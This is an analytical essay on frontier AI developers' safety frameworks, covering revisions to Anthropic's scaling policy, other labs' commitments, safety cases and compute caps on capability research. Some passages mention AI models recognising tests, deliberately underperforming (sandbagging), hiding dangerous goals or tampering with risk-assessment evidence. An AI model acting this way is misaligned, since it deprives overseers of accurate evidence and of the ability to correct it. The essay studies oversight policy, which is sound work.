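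A test can also wrongly rule out a danger if the testers do not get the model to perform at its best. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a test with a single attempt will usually miss that ability. A patient attacker who can recognise a good answer will keep trying, and over 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

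A pause tied to a capability threshold depends on tests in which the model is trying. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the results unreliable evidence of its character. It may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the company could then measure an ability well below the real one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may be aware of tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes. Running more tests of the same kind helps little, because the model may well recognise them by the same signs.

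The problem gets worse as models do more of the research. Anthropic warns that at the automated research threshold, AI models may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and it recommends that developers then consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence. Models already play a small part in the process, as the August report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, which covers Claude models.

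### Answers that come late

Careful testing takes time, and the company is usually in a hurry. Anthropic found that requiring a full round of tests every three months pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, so it lengthened the interval to six months. Its last round under the old rule finished three days late because the teams had used the time to improve the tests. The breach was tiny and arguably a good decision, but it shows how a deadline can conflict with careful testing. If the tests end a few days before a launch, anyone who doubts the results has to argue for an expensive delay when everyone else is ready to go.

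A developer may decide to use a model internally before it knows whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model to help build its successor during that time. Outside judgement takes longer. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. That was 16 weeks after 15 July and four days before Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 appeared.

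Amodei's proposed legislation, as Lifland quotes it, would move part of the decision earlier by requiring a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model and each time it begins to use one internally. A company would then have to consider the danger before paying for the model, though it would know much less about what the model could do.

### Whether a safety case should set the pace

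Nobody can specify today which tests and safeguards a much stronger model will need, so developers have begun to replace fixed lists with a more flexible requirement to argue convincingly that the model is safe. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and recommends strong arguments instead. People disagree about whether such arguments should also determine how fast AI development goes.

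Amodei prefers blocking models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, the government could block a model but would have to follow a defined procedure to keep its decisions from being secret or arbitrary. Considering safeguards as well as capability is attractive because a rule based only on capability might have stopped the July models, whose risk METR judged to be low.

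The August risk report illustrates what reviewers would have to judge. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, one of which is that severe misalignment that is undetected and present across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lesser claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately made training go wrong, the way the company trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic describes two of the four as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so readers have to decide whether the four together justify "very unlikely".

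Several reasons to think a model is safe add up to more when they are independent. In an invented example, reviewers begin with a 20% suspicion that a model has hidden dangerous goals and want to get below 1%. The odds of danger have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so the evidence must be about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes half the time because it sometimes notices the test and behaves. One pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, and five independent passes multiply them by 32, which is enough. But if the dangerous model notices either all five tests or none, five passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the suspicion falls only to 11%.

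In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that this method is not yet reliable enough to determine the pace of development. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that dangerous models would usually get through, and would then have official approval. Without a clear standard, reviewers could also favour one company over another, or block development for so long that an adversary developed such models first.

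Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it proposes having third parties decide which arguments are adequate. That would deal with the company's conflict of interest, but outside reviewers would have no better science to work with than the company does.

Westover also thinks that safety cases would be the wrong way to set the pace even if there were a perfect way to tell which deployments would do harm. A company with poor security might get close to a dangerous capability, and a thief could steal its methods before it had deployed anything. Other countries would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. If a model's bad behaviour in public could lead to a block, companies would have a reason to deploy and test less, and the public would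 know less about what AI can do.

Some of these objections do not apply to Amodei's version, which covers training and internal use as well as release, and counts security among the risks to assess. It still would not cover the improvements in method that researchers find between training runs. The objection about credibility is harder to answer, because others can believe a promise to stop at some future level of danger only if they trust both the company's measurements and its resolve.

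Westover would rather have simple limits now, such as keeping models out of AI research for their first six months or sharply capping the compute used for that research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. Lifland agrees but would still give the government the power to block a model, which he considers better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. For now, combining this power with a cap looks sturdier than either measure alone, because the cap would set the general pace and the government could stop a model that was plainly dangerous. Safety cases would still be needed eventually, because whoever decides when it is safe to lift the cap will need the science that Westover says does not yet exist.

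## What happened to the threshold pledges

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all of them, so critics can see what the company promised and when it changed those promises. A long list of revisions partly reflects good record-keeping, and rivals with shorter lists have not necessarily kept more of their promises.

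### The pledge of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It grouped these procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards much stronger models would need.

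Anthropic could have reached ASL-3 with no rule about what would stop it next, so it also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below.

Anthropic doubted from the start that it could meet the highest levels alone. For example, it might be impossible for one company to make a model robust against misuse by hostile states. Anthropic hoped that by the time those levels applied, its thresholds would have helped alarm other developers and governments into acting too, so the pledge depended partly on a political forecast.

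The first rewrite, in October 2024, kept the pledge but changed much of the policy around it. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. After the rewrite, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability justified ASL-3 at the level first chosen. The company also withdrew a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, but it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

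*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, describes a subtler change. The old policy required "containment", which was meant to guard against both the model escaping and someone stealing it. The new policy required only security, though according to the comparison the difference hardly mattered at ASL-3.

Anthropic admitted to a few lapses in the policy's first year. Besides the late tests and missing techniques already described, it had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy without first amending the policy. It conceded that the old text could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, but outsiders learned of the change only because the company chose to report it.

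### The weeks before Claude Opus 4

The pledge had its first serious test on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic kept the pledge, putting ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. The company had not established that the model was over the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic had revised the policy twice in the preceding eight weeks. On 31 March it dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable point about the levels, but the promise had also guaranteed that the company would know its next stopping point before it reached the current one, and a duty to reconsider the list guarantees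 much less.

Anthropic was also not fully open about this change. In the policy document's changelog, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. The summary on its website mentions only the new promise to reconsider thresholds, so someone who read the summary alone would have thought the policy had gained a commitment.

The second revision, which Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote, came on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 includes security against theft, and until then the only insiders it didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version also exempted sophisticated insiders acting on their own and less sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

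The company argued that a biological catastrophe becomes much more likely when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that this would more probably happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once, and nobody could take it back.

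The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning. If Anthropic already met the older standard, it had little need to narrow it that week. If it did not, the old wording would have required a delay, which the edit avoided. The published reasons concern the level of risk and do not establish whether Anthropic met the older standard.

### How the pause pledge ended

The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with the separate company plans and industry recommendations described above. It put the demanding standards in the recommendations, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of them that "we cannot commit to following them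 unilaterally".

The company put three things in the pledge's place, all of them meant to work through publicity.

The company's old policy required it to keep risk below an acceptable level, while the new one requires it to describe the level of risk and defend it. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much danger remains. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and say so when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

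Anthropic's safety roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security projects it had planned and finished an internal study of its data retention. It met its jailbreak-finding goal almost three months early. However, launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable.

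The last replacement is outside review. Experts with no financial interest in Anthropic receive a risk report redacted only where the law requires, and publish their opinion of its reasoning and of the company's redactions to the public version. But the policy requires a full review only when the report covers a model over the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. The company's own leaders or its oversight bodies decide whether the public version omits that much. No model was over the threshold when the requirement took effect in February, so no full review was required then.

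Anthropic retained some firm commitments besides the ASL-3 protections and the competitor-dependent delays. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence employees about safety, and to pay an outside party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's procedures.

### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had proved ambiguous, so when a model neared a threshold, the company had only a weak case for asking anyone else to act. For example, it had supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute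 RAND considers its standard for security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" to achieve.

The company could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for rejecting this option, which outsiders would have found much harder to detect.

These reasons rest on the argument that a pause by one company would achieve little. Suppose that five developers each contribute two percentage points to a 10% risk of catastrophe (the numbers are invented). If the most careful one stops, a risk of at least 8% remains. If its customers and researchers then move to less careful rivals, the total risk might not fall at all, and the world would have lost a company that does a lot of safety research. On this view, a rigid pledge that no rival shared would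 have done little good even if Anthropic had kept it.

Critics were unconvinced, and their most damaging complaint was about trust. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, said that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. If so, people may have taken jobs there, defended the company or worried less about regulation because of a restraint that its board could vote to remove. This is the same time inconsistency problem as in the flood plain example. The company had already received much of the benefit of the promise when it withdrew the part that would have required a sacrifice.

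Karnofsky partly anticipates this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anyone who had read the whole document had fair notice, but someone who relied on the opening summary or a conversation with an employee might not have.

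The warning also raises a difficulty for Anthropic's defence. If the old policy already allowed for reckless competitors, Anthropic could have waited until it needed that exception. It removed the pledge even though it wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A narrower amendment could have kept the duty to pause and specified in detail when it would lapse.

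Ambiguous test results are also a poor reason to give up a duty to stop. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is ordinarily a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 on this basis. The better argument for giving up the duty is practical, because a rule that stopped work after every ambiguous result would halt it almost permanently once models became strong.

The invented example also treats the developers as independent, although followers copy leaders and distil their models. A pause by a leading developer could therefore slow some of those behind, making the pause worth more than its own two points. The effect would probably have been small and brief in late 2026, when Anthropic was only one point ahead of OpenAI on the index described earlier. It would be larger for a company with a long lead.

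Anthropic has a good case that its old pledge was a bad rule for 2026, but that does little to reassure anyone deciding whether to rely on its next pledge. The company made the old pledge despite having named many of these difficulties in 2023, including that it probably could not reach the higher levels alone.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy in April (twice), May and July 2026. Several of the changes strengthened oversight. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic also now needs the trust's approval for the reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trust. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose any redactions from its public reports.

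Other changes reduced the number of people who could object. In February Anthropic promised to show final, unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has had to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a partly redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of the material, which are real concerns. But the policy relies on employees to notice when the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report. Anthropic also replaced the requirement for "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft with a more general promise to solicit internal feedback.

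The May revision made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons easier to reach in one way and harder in another, so it is unclear whether the threshold is stricter overall. Previously, a model had to be able to help cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. But the model must now be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, whereas before, it only had to help an expert team significantly.

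The threshold for automated research moved more consistently. In February it applied to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this fixed baseline with an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI. It also clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, and required a trend that "could lead" to still greater acceleration.

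By July it had to be one that "seems likely to lead" there, and Anthropic had added the second baseline, its own fastest sustained pace. Each edit has a sensible explanation, and together they made the threshold harder to reach by that route. The July version took effect on July 8. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2.

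The April version also let Anthropic meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, without having to observe one, and Anthropic did so seven months later.

### The threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic reported the news in investor documents for its planned first public sale of shares, and Zinner compared the three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

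The amendment offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all. A company with that much at stake might have preferred to wait. Anthropic's willingness to determine that the threshold had been met counts against the suspicion that it would always find a reason to say no. But the determination also required much less of the company than it would have a year earlier, because the policy no longer tied the threshold to a pause. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

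Under the July version, meeting the threshold triggers the plans the company had already listed for automated research. The policy sets no deadline for them. One of them, the system for finding jailbreaks, was already finished. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop or delay anything, or to meet the stricter standard that the company recommends to the whole industry at this threshold. Later that month, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but its threshold policy did not require the delay.

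Even the duty to seek outside review is unclear. The minimum requirement applies to a risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November determination was based on expected models and the overall rate of progress, so on a strict reading the requirement may not yet cover any model. Anthropic does promise outside review at this threshold in its list of plans, and the next risk report, due by about February 2027, will show which reading the company adopts.

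The old policy, which Anthropic had rewritten eight and a half months earlier, would have made the week much harder. From March 2025, it had a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, with its own required safeguards, and the company had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Anthropic could have gained some time by replying that no existing model had crossed the threshold. Once one did, it would have had to choose between building security it thought might be impossible to achieve alone, stopping, or rewriting the policy in full view of investors.

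### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. These limits were as close to a promise to pause as anything Anthropic had written.

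On 15 April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four ratings to two. A model rated High now needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The structure is similar, but the decision now depends on a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough rather than on a score. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving its other rules to cover it, and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

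The company announced these changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spotted another that was missing from its list. The 2023 version had required tests on models given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, and the new version mostly did not. Such tests show what a determined attacker might get out of a model, so a low score is less reassuring without them. Of all the changes by the leading developers, this comes closest to an unannounced revision.

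OpenAI's timing resembles Anthropic's. In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have earned a High rating. It revised its framework in April. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and for the first time treated a release as High in biology. It added the safeguards the revised framework required, so it kept the revised promise the first time it applied.

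Google DeepMind was more cautious from the beginning. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 named "critical capability levels", described how the company aimed to test for them, and presented much of the plan as exploratory. A February 2025 revision recommended a level of security for each threshold and addressed models that might deceive their developers. A September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

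The September revision made Google DeepMind's framework stricter on paper and covered internal use, which most promises leave out. Its record therefore looks steadier than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But Google DeepMind had never promised as firmly to stop, so it had less to take back, and ranking developers by the number of promises they have broken would favor those that promised least.

### The Seoul commitments

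At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The first part, publishing a framework, is easy to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the deadline, which suggests that a date and a public list of names can get companies to publish even without a penalty. Mistral AI, from the host country, missed the deadline, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

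Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline only formally, by publishing a draft that applied to future models and promising a finished version within three months. It had not published that version by the end of May, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and it released its framework in August. None of the companies that were late or absent appears to have suffered much as a result.

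Publication alone is also weak evidence of quality. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. The Seoul text is vague about when a company must share such information, so Google could dispute the charge.

The clause about not developing a model at all has received less attention. Anthropic signed it, but the company's February 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment. The policy lets Anthropic proceed with a model whose risk is high in absolute terms if it explains why the benefits justify doing so and follows the approval rules already described.

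### Whether revisions come just before a promise binds

The table sorts the main cases. The last column gives the event that would have put each promise to the test.

| Promise | What happened | Verdict | When it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define each level's tests in advance | The company ended it on 31 March 2025, in the changelog but not in the website summary | Dropped, half quietly | 52 days later, when ASL-3 took effect |
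| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against most insiders | The company narrowed it on 14 May 2025 | Openly revised | 8 days later |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards when a model may need them | They were ready for Claude Opus 4 | Kept, as narrowed | 22 May 2025 |
| Anthropic: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | The company ended it on 24 February 2026 | Openly dropped | Probably within a year, at the automated research threshold |
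| Anthropic: sabotage reports on models clearly beyond Opus 4.5 | It published one for Opus 4.6 | Kept | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards | The company replaced the rule in April 2025 | Openly revised | 3 months later, with its first High release |
| OpenAI: test models with extra training | The company mostly removed this in April 2025 and did not list the change | Quietly dropped | The same release |
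| Google DeepMind: test for critical capability levels | The laboratory added thresholds and reviews in 2025 | Openly revised, partly stricter | No single date |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | The leading developers did, and at least four signatories did not | Mixed | February 2025 |
| xAI: finish its framework in three months | It took six | Missed | May 2025 |

The important loosenings cluster in time. Anthropic's policy had existed for 611 days when ASL-3 took effect, and two of the three revisions in that period fell within the last 52 days. If the company had picked its dates at random, the chance of at least two falling that late would have been about 2%. This figure overstates the evidence, because the 52-day window was chosen after seeing the dates, and three revisions are a small sample.

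Companies also have an innocent reason to revise a rule just before it applies. Staff who have to implement it discover which parts are vague, pointless or impossible, and they may not have looked closely before. Revisions would therefore cluster just before rules apply whether companies were learning or giving in to temptation.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If developers were only correcting mistakes, they should sometimes find, shortly before a rule applied, that it was too weak. But the clearest changes made at that stage all reduced what the company had to do. The clearest tightenings in this record concerned oversight or dangers that were still some way off, such as the threshold for AI research that Anthropic added in 2024. This is some evidence that pressure led developers to loosen their rules, though ASL-3 shows that a company can keep a promise despite pressure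 when the safeguards are not too burdensome.

A notice period would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, since a company correcting an honest mistake can usually announce the correction in advance. Anthropic's rules require the board to approve a change after consulting the Trust, but the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. If Anthropic had promised twelve months' notice, as Company B did in the earlier example, its pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards would still have been in force when it met its threshold in November 2026.

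## Caps on compute for capability research

Under a compute cap, a company limits the computing power it spends on making models more capable, and an auditor with access to its chip records could check the figure. The cap applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. A company that has instead promised to pause at a capability threshold has a reason to decide that its model is still below the threshold, and a compute cap removes that temptation. The company can still weaken the promise by choosing what to count as capability research or by buying more chips.

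### Three promises about compute

A company could cap the number of operations in any single training run, cap the share of its total compute that goes to capability research, or guarantee a minimum share for safety research.

Only a cap on the share of compute used for capability research limits that research as a whole. A ceiling on individual training runs doesn't restrict smaller experiments, and a minimum share for safety may not slow anything. Suppose a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. It could raise the safety share to 25% by serving fewer customers, without delaying its next model.

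A developer can cap its compute for capability research by committing minimum shares to other uses. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause. Under their proposal, the company must also publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute. Auditors then don't need to decide whether a project is really about safety, because a company that passed off capability work as safety research would be giving that work to its rivals.

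A developer that promises a percentage also has to say what it is a percentage of. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of a company's research budget is much less than a third of its compute if most of its chips serve customers.

### Why a ceiling on single runs weakens

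Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this lets more developers reach a given level of performance and lets each developer get more performance from the same resources. A fixed ceiling on operations therefore permits stronger models every year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The estimate comes from comparing the length of tasks that models of different sizes could complete within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If a company promised never to use more than 10²⁷ operations in one training run, a run at that ceiling would be worth 3.5 × 10²⁷ of today's operations after one year and about 12 × 10²⁷ after two. To keep the same limit on capability,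 the company would have to lower the ceiling to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ after one year and 8.2 × 10²⁵ after two. Even then, the ceiling would not cover later training and longer computing time, which account for a growing share of improvements.

A cap could instead limit how powerful the resulting model is. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Better methods do not weaken such a limit, but someone has to predict how powerful a model will be before the company trains it.

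### The proposal to move compute out of capability research

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed that developers first publish audited reports on their compute use and then move much of that compute away from capability research. The table shows their example company before and after the move. I calculated the 1% in the second row from their totals.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
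|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle: spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% | 7% |

Customer work appears in two rows because the compute behind it also helps capability research if the company trains its next model on the answers it produced for customers. Adding this work brings the capabilities total to 66% before the move and 20% after it.

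Capability research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only 7 to safety-type research. The company would earn more from its existing models while building new ones more slowly, which makes the proposal easier to afford than a pause that left the chips idle. But a cap alone is a poor guide to how much safety research a company will do, because most of the freed compute can go to customers.

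Larsen and Dean estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (the period of very rapid progress in which AI does the research) by about a year. They call the estimate rough, say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

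Others in AI safety prefer waiting periods. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

### What counts as capability research

Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models at all more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use the exempt compute to greatly improve its models.

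That condition is hard to meet, because useful safety research often has side benefits. For example, a tool that detects when a model is reasoning deceptively might also reveal why some training runs fail. Under the strict rule, work on the tool would then count towards the cap and compete for compute with the next model. A company might respond by dropping the tool, in which case a safety measure would have reduced safety research. A looser rule would exempt the tool, but it would also give every team a reason to describe its work as safety research.

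Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability research that meets three criteria: restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, the restriction should still work when companies relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They note that counting everything a company does would meet all three. They exempt some work so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and people outside the companies can use the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. They would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if those proved too hard to judge.

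Activities that use little compute count as negligible under the cap. This keeps the accounting manageable, but a good idea can take almost no compute to come up with. The cap limits how many ideas a company can test at scale, but not how good they are. As AI models get better at choosing experiments, a company may make more progress with the same amount of compute.

Mistakes in classifying research could matter a good deal. In the example company after the move, if half of the 11% assigned to other research improved its models, the true share for capabilities would be 25.5% instead of 20%.

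### What the one-year estimate depends on

Estimating how much a compute cap would delay research requires an assumption about how strongly research speed depends on compute. Taking away three quarters of researchers' chips may slow them only a little if they are limited mainly by a lack of good ideas, but it may slow them by nearly three quarters if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

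Gan's model offers a rough check. It assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves research with 23% of its original compute. The square root of 0.23 is 0.48, so research would run at about half its original speed.

The delay is shorter than this suggests, because the company keeps acquiring chips. Gan considers a period of rapid progress that would last 18 months at full speed, with total compute doubling every six months. Research capacity, which follows the square root, then doubles every twelve. If m is the slowed pace as a fraction of full speed, the period ends after t months, where

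m × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

Gan calculates that halving the research share would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months. With m at 0.48, the same equation gives a t of about 27 months, so the cut to 15% delays the end by about nine months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be about 19 months.

The delay also depends on the assumed relationship between compute and the pace of progress. It falls to six or seven months if the pace scales with compute to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.5 (the square root), and rises to almost twelve if the pace is proportional to compute. Larsen and Dean's figure of a year is therefore plausible but a little high by this model. Their cap might also begin before the period of rapid progress, which would add to the delay by slowing the earlier months too.

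All these figures also assume that the company keeps to the cap, that the starting share is 64%, and that no uncapped rival is close behind. If a rival is close behind, the cap delays the company by nine months and the world by perhaps one or two months.

### How growth undoes a cap

A percentage cap allows more compute for capability research as the company's total compute grows. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and cuts capability research from 64 units to 15. The table shows the compute for capability research with and without the cut as the company's total compute doubles.

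| Doublings of total compute | Total | Capability research with the 15% cap | Capability research at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 64 |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 128 |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 256 |
| 2.1 | 427 | 64 | 273 |

After n doublings, the capped company has 15 × 2ⁿ units for capability research. This reaches the original 64 when 2ⁿ = 64/15, after about 2.1 doublings.

How long growth takes to undo the cut depends on the company. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, doubling every six months. At that rate, growth would undo the cut in just under 13 months. Gan regards this as a fast case, and spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute at about 2.2 times a year. At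 that rate, the cut would last 22 months.

Better methods shorten this time further. If compute grew fourfold in a year and each unit also became 3.5 times as effective, the company would regain its old effective research compute in less than seven months. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the cap would also slow the search for better methods.

Even after that point, the cap keeps the company behind where it would have been, because at every stage the company has less than a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have had. But capability research would not stay at its reduced level for more than a year or two.

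A company could hold capability research at 15 units by promising to lower the cap as its total compute grows, to 7.5% after one doubling and 3.75% after two. It could also state the cap in chip-hours, adjusted for the quality of the chips. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure what models can do and adjust the required shares to match, which would also account for better methods.

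Slowing the purchase of chips is harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model as Gan, treats compute as growing "whatever the lab does", which is realistic over a year or two. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before it uses the chips. Moving compute to customers might even speed up later growth, because their payments could finance more chips.

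### Whether customers should pay for safety

Gan asks where a developer should find compute for more safety research, using a model of a single company. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The model covers the 18 months from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control.

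The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by 0.69 halves all later danger. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

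Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of ability arrives. It also lengthens the time people live with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers the first effect is larger, so a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from serving customers.

Serving customers less can nevertheless be a better way to get chips for safety work than slowing capability research. When the company finishes its strongest model, it can use the chips freed from capability research to serve customers. Slowing the research delays this, so customers lose some service that way too. If customers can use all the freed chips, serving them less now yields about a third more safety for the same loss of service. If they can use none of them, slowing capability research takes less service away from customers.

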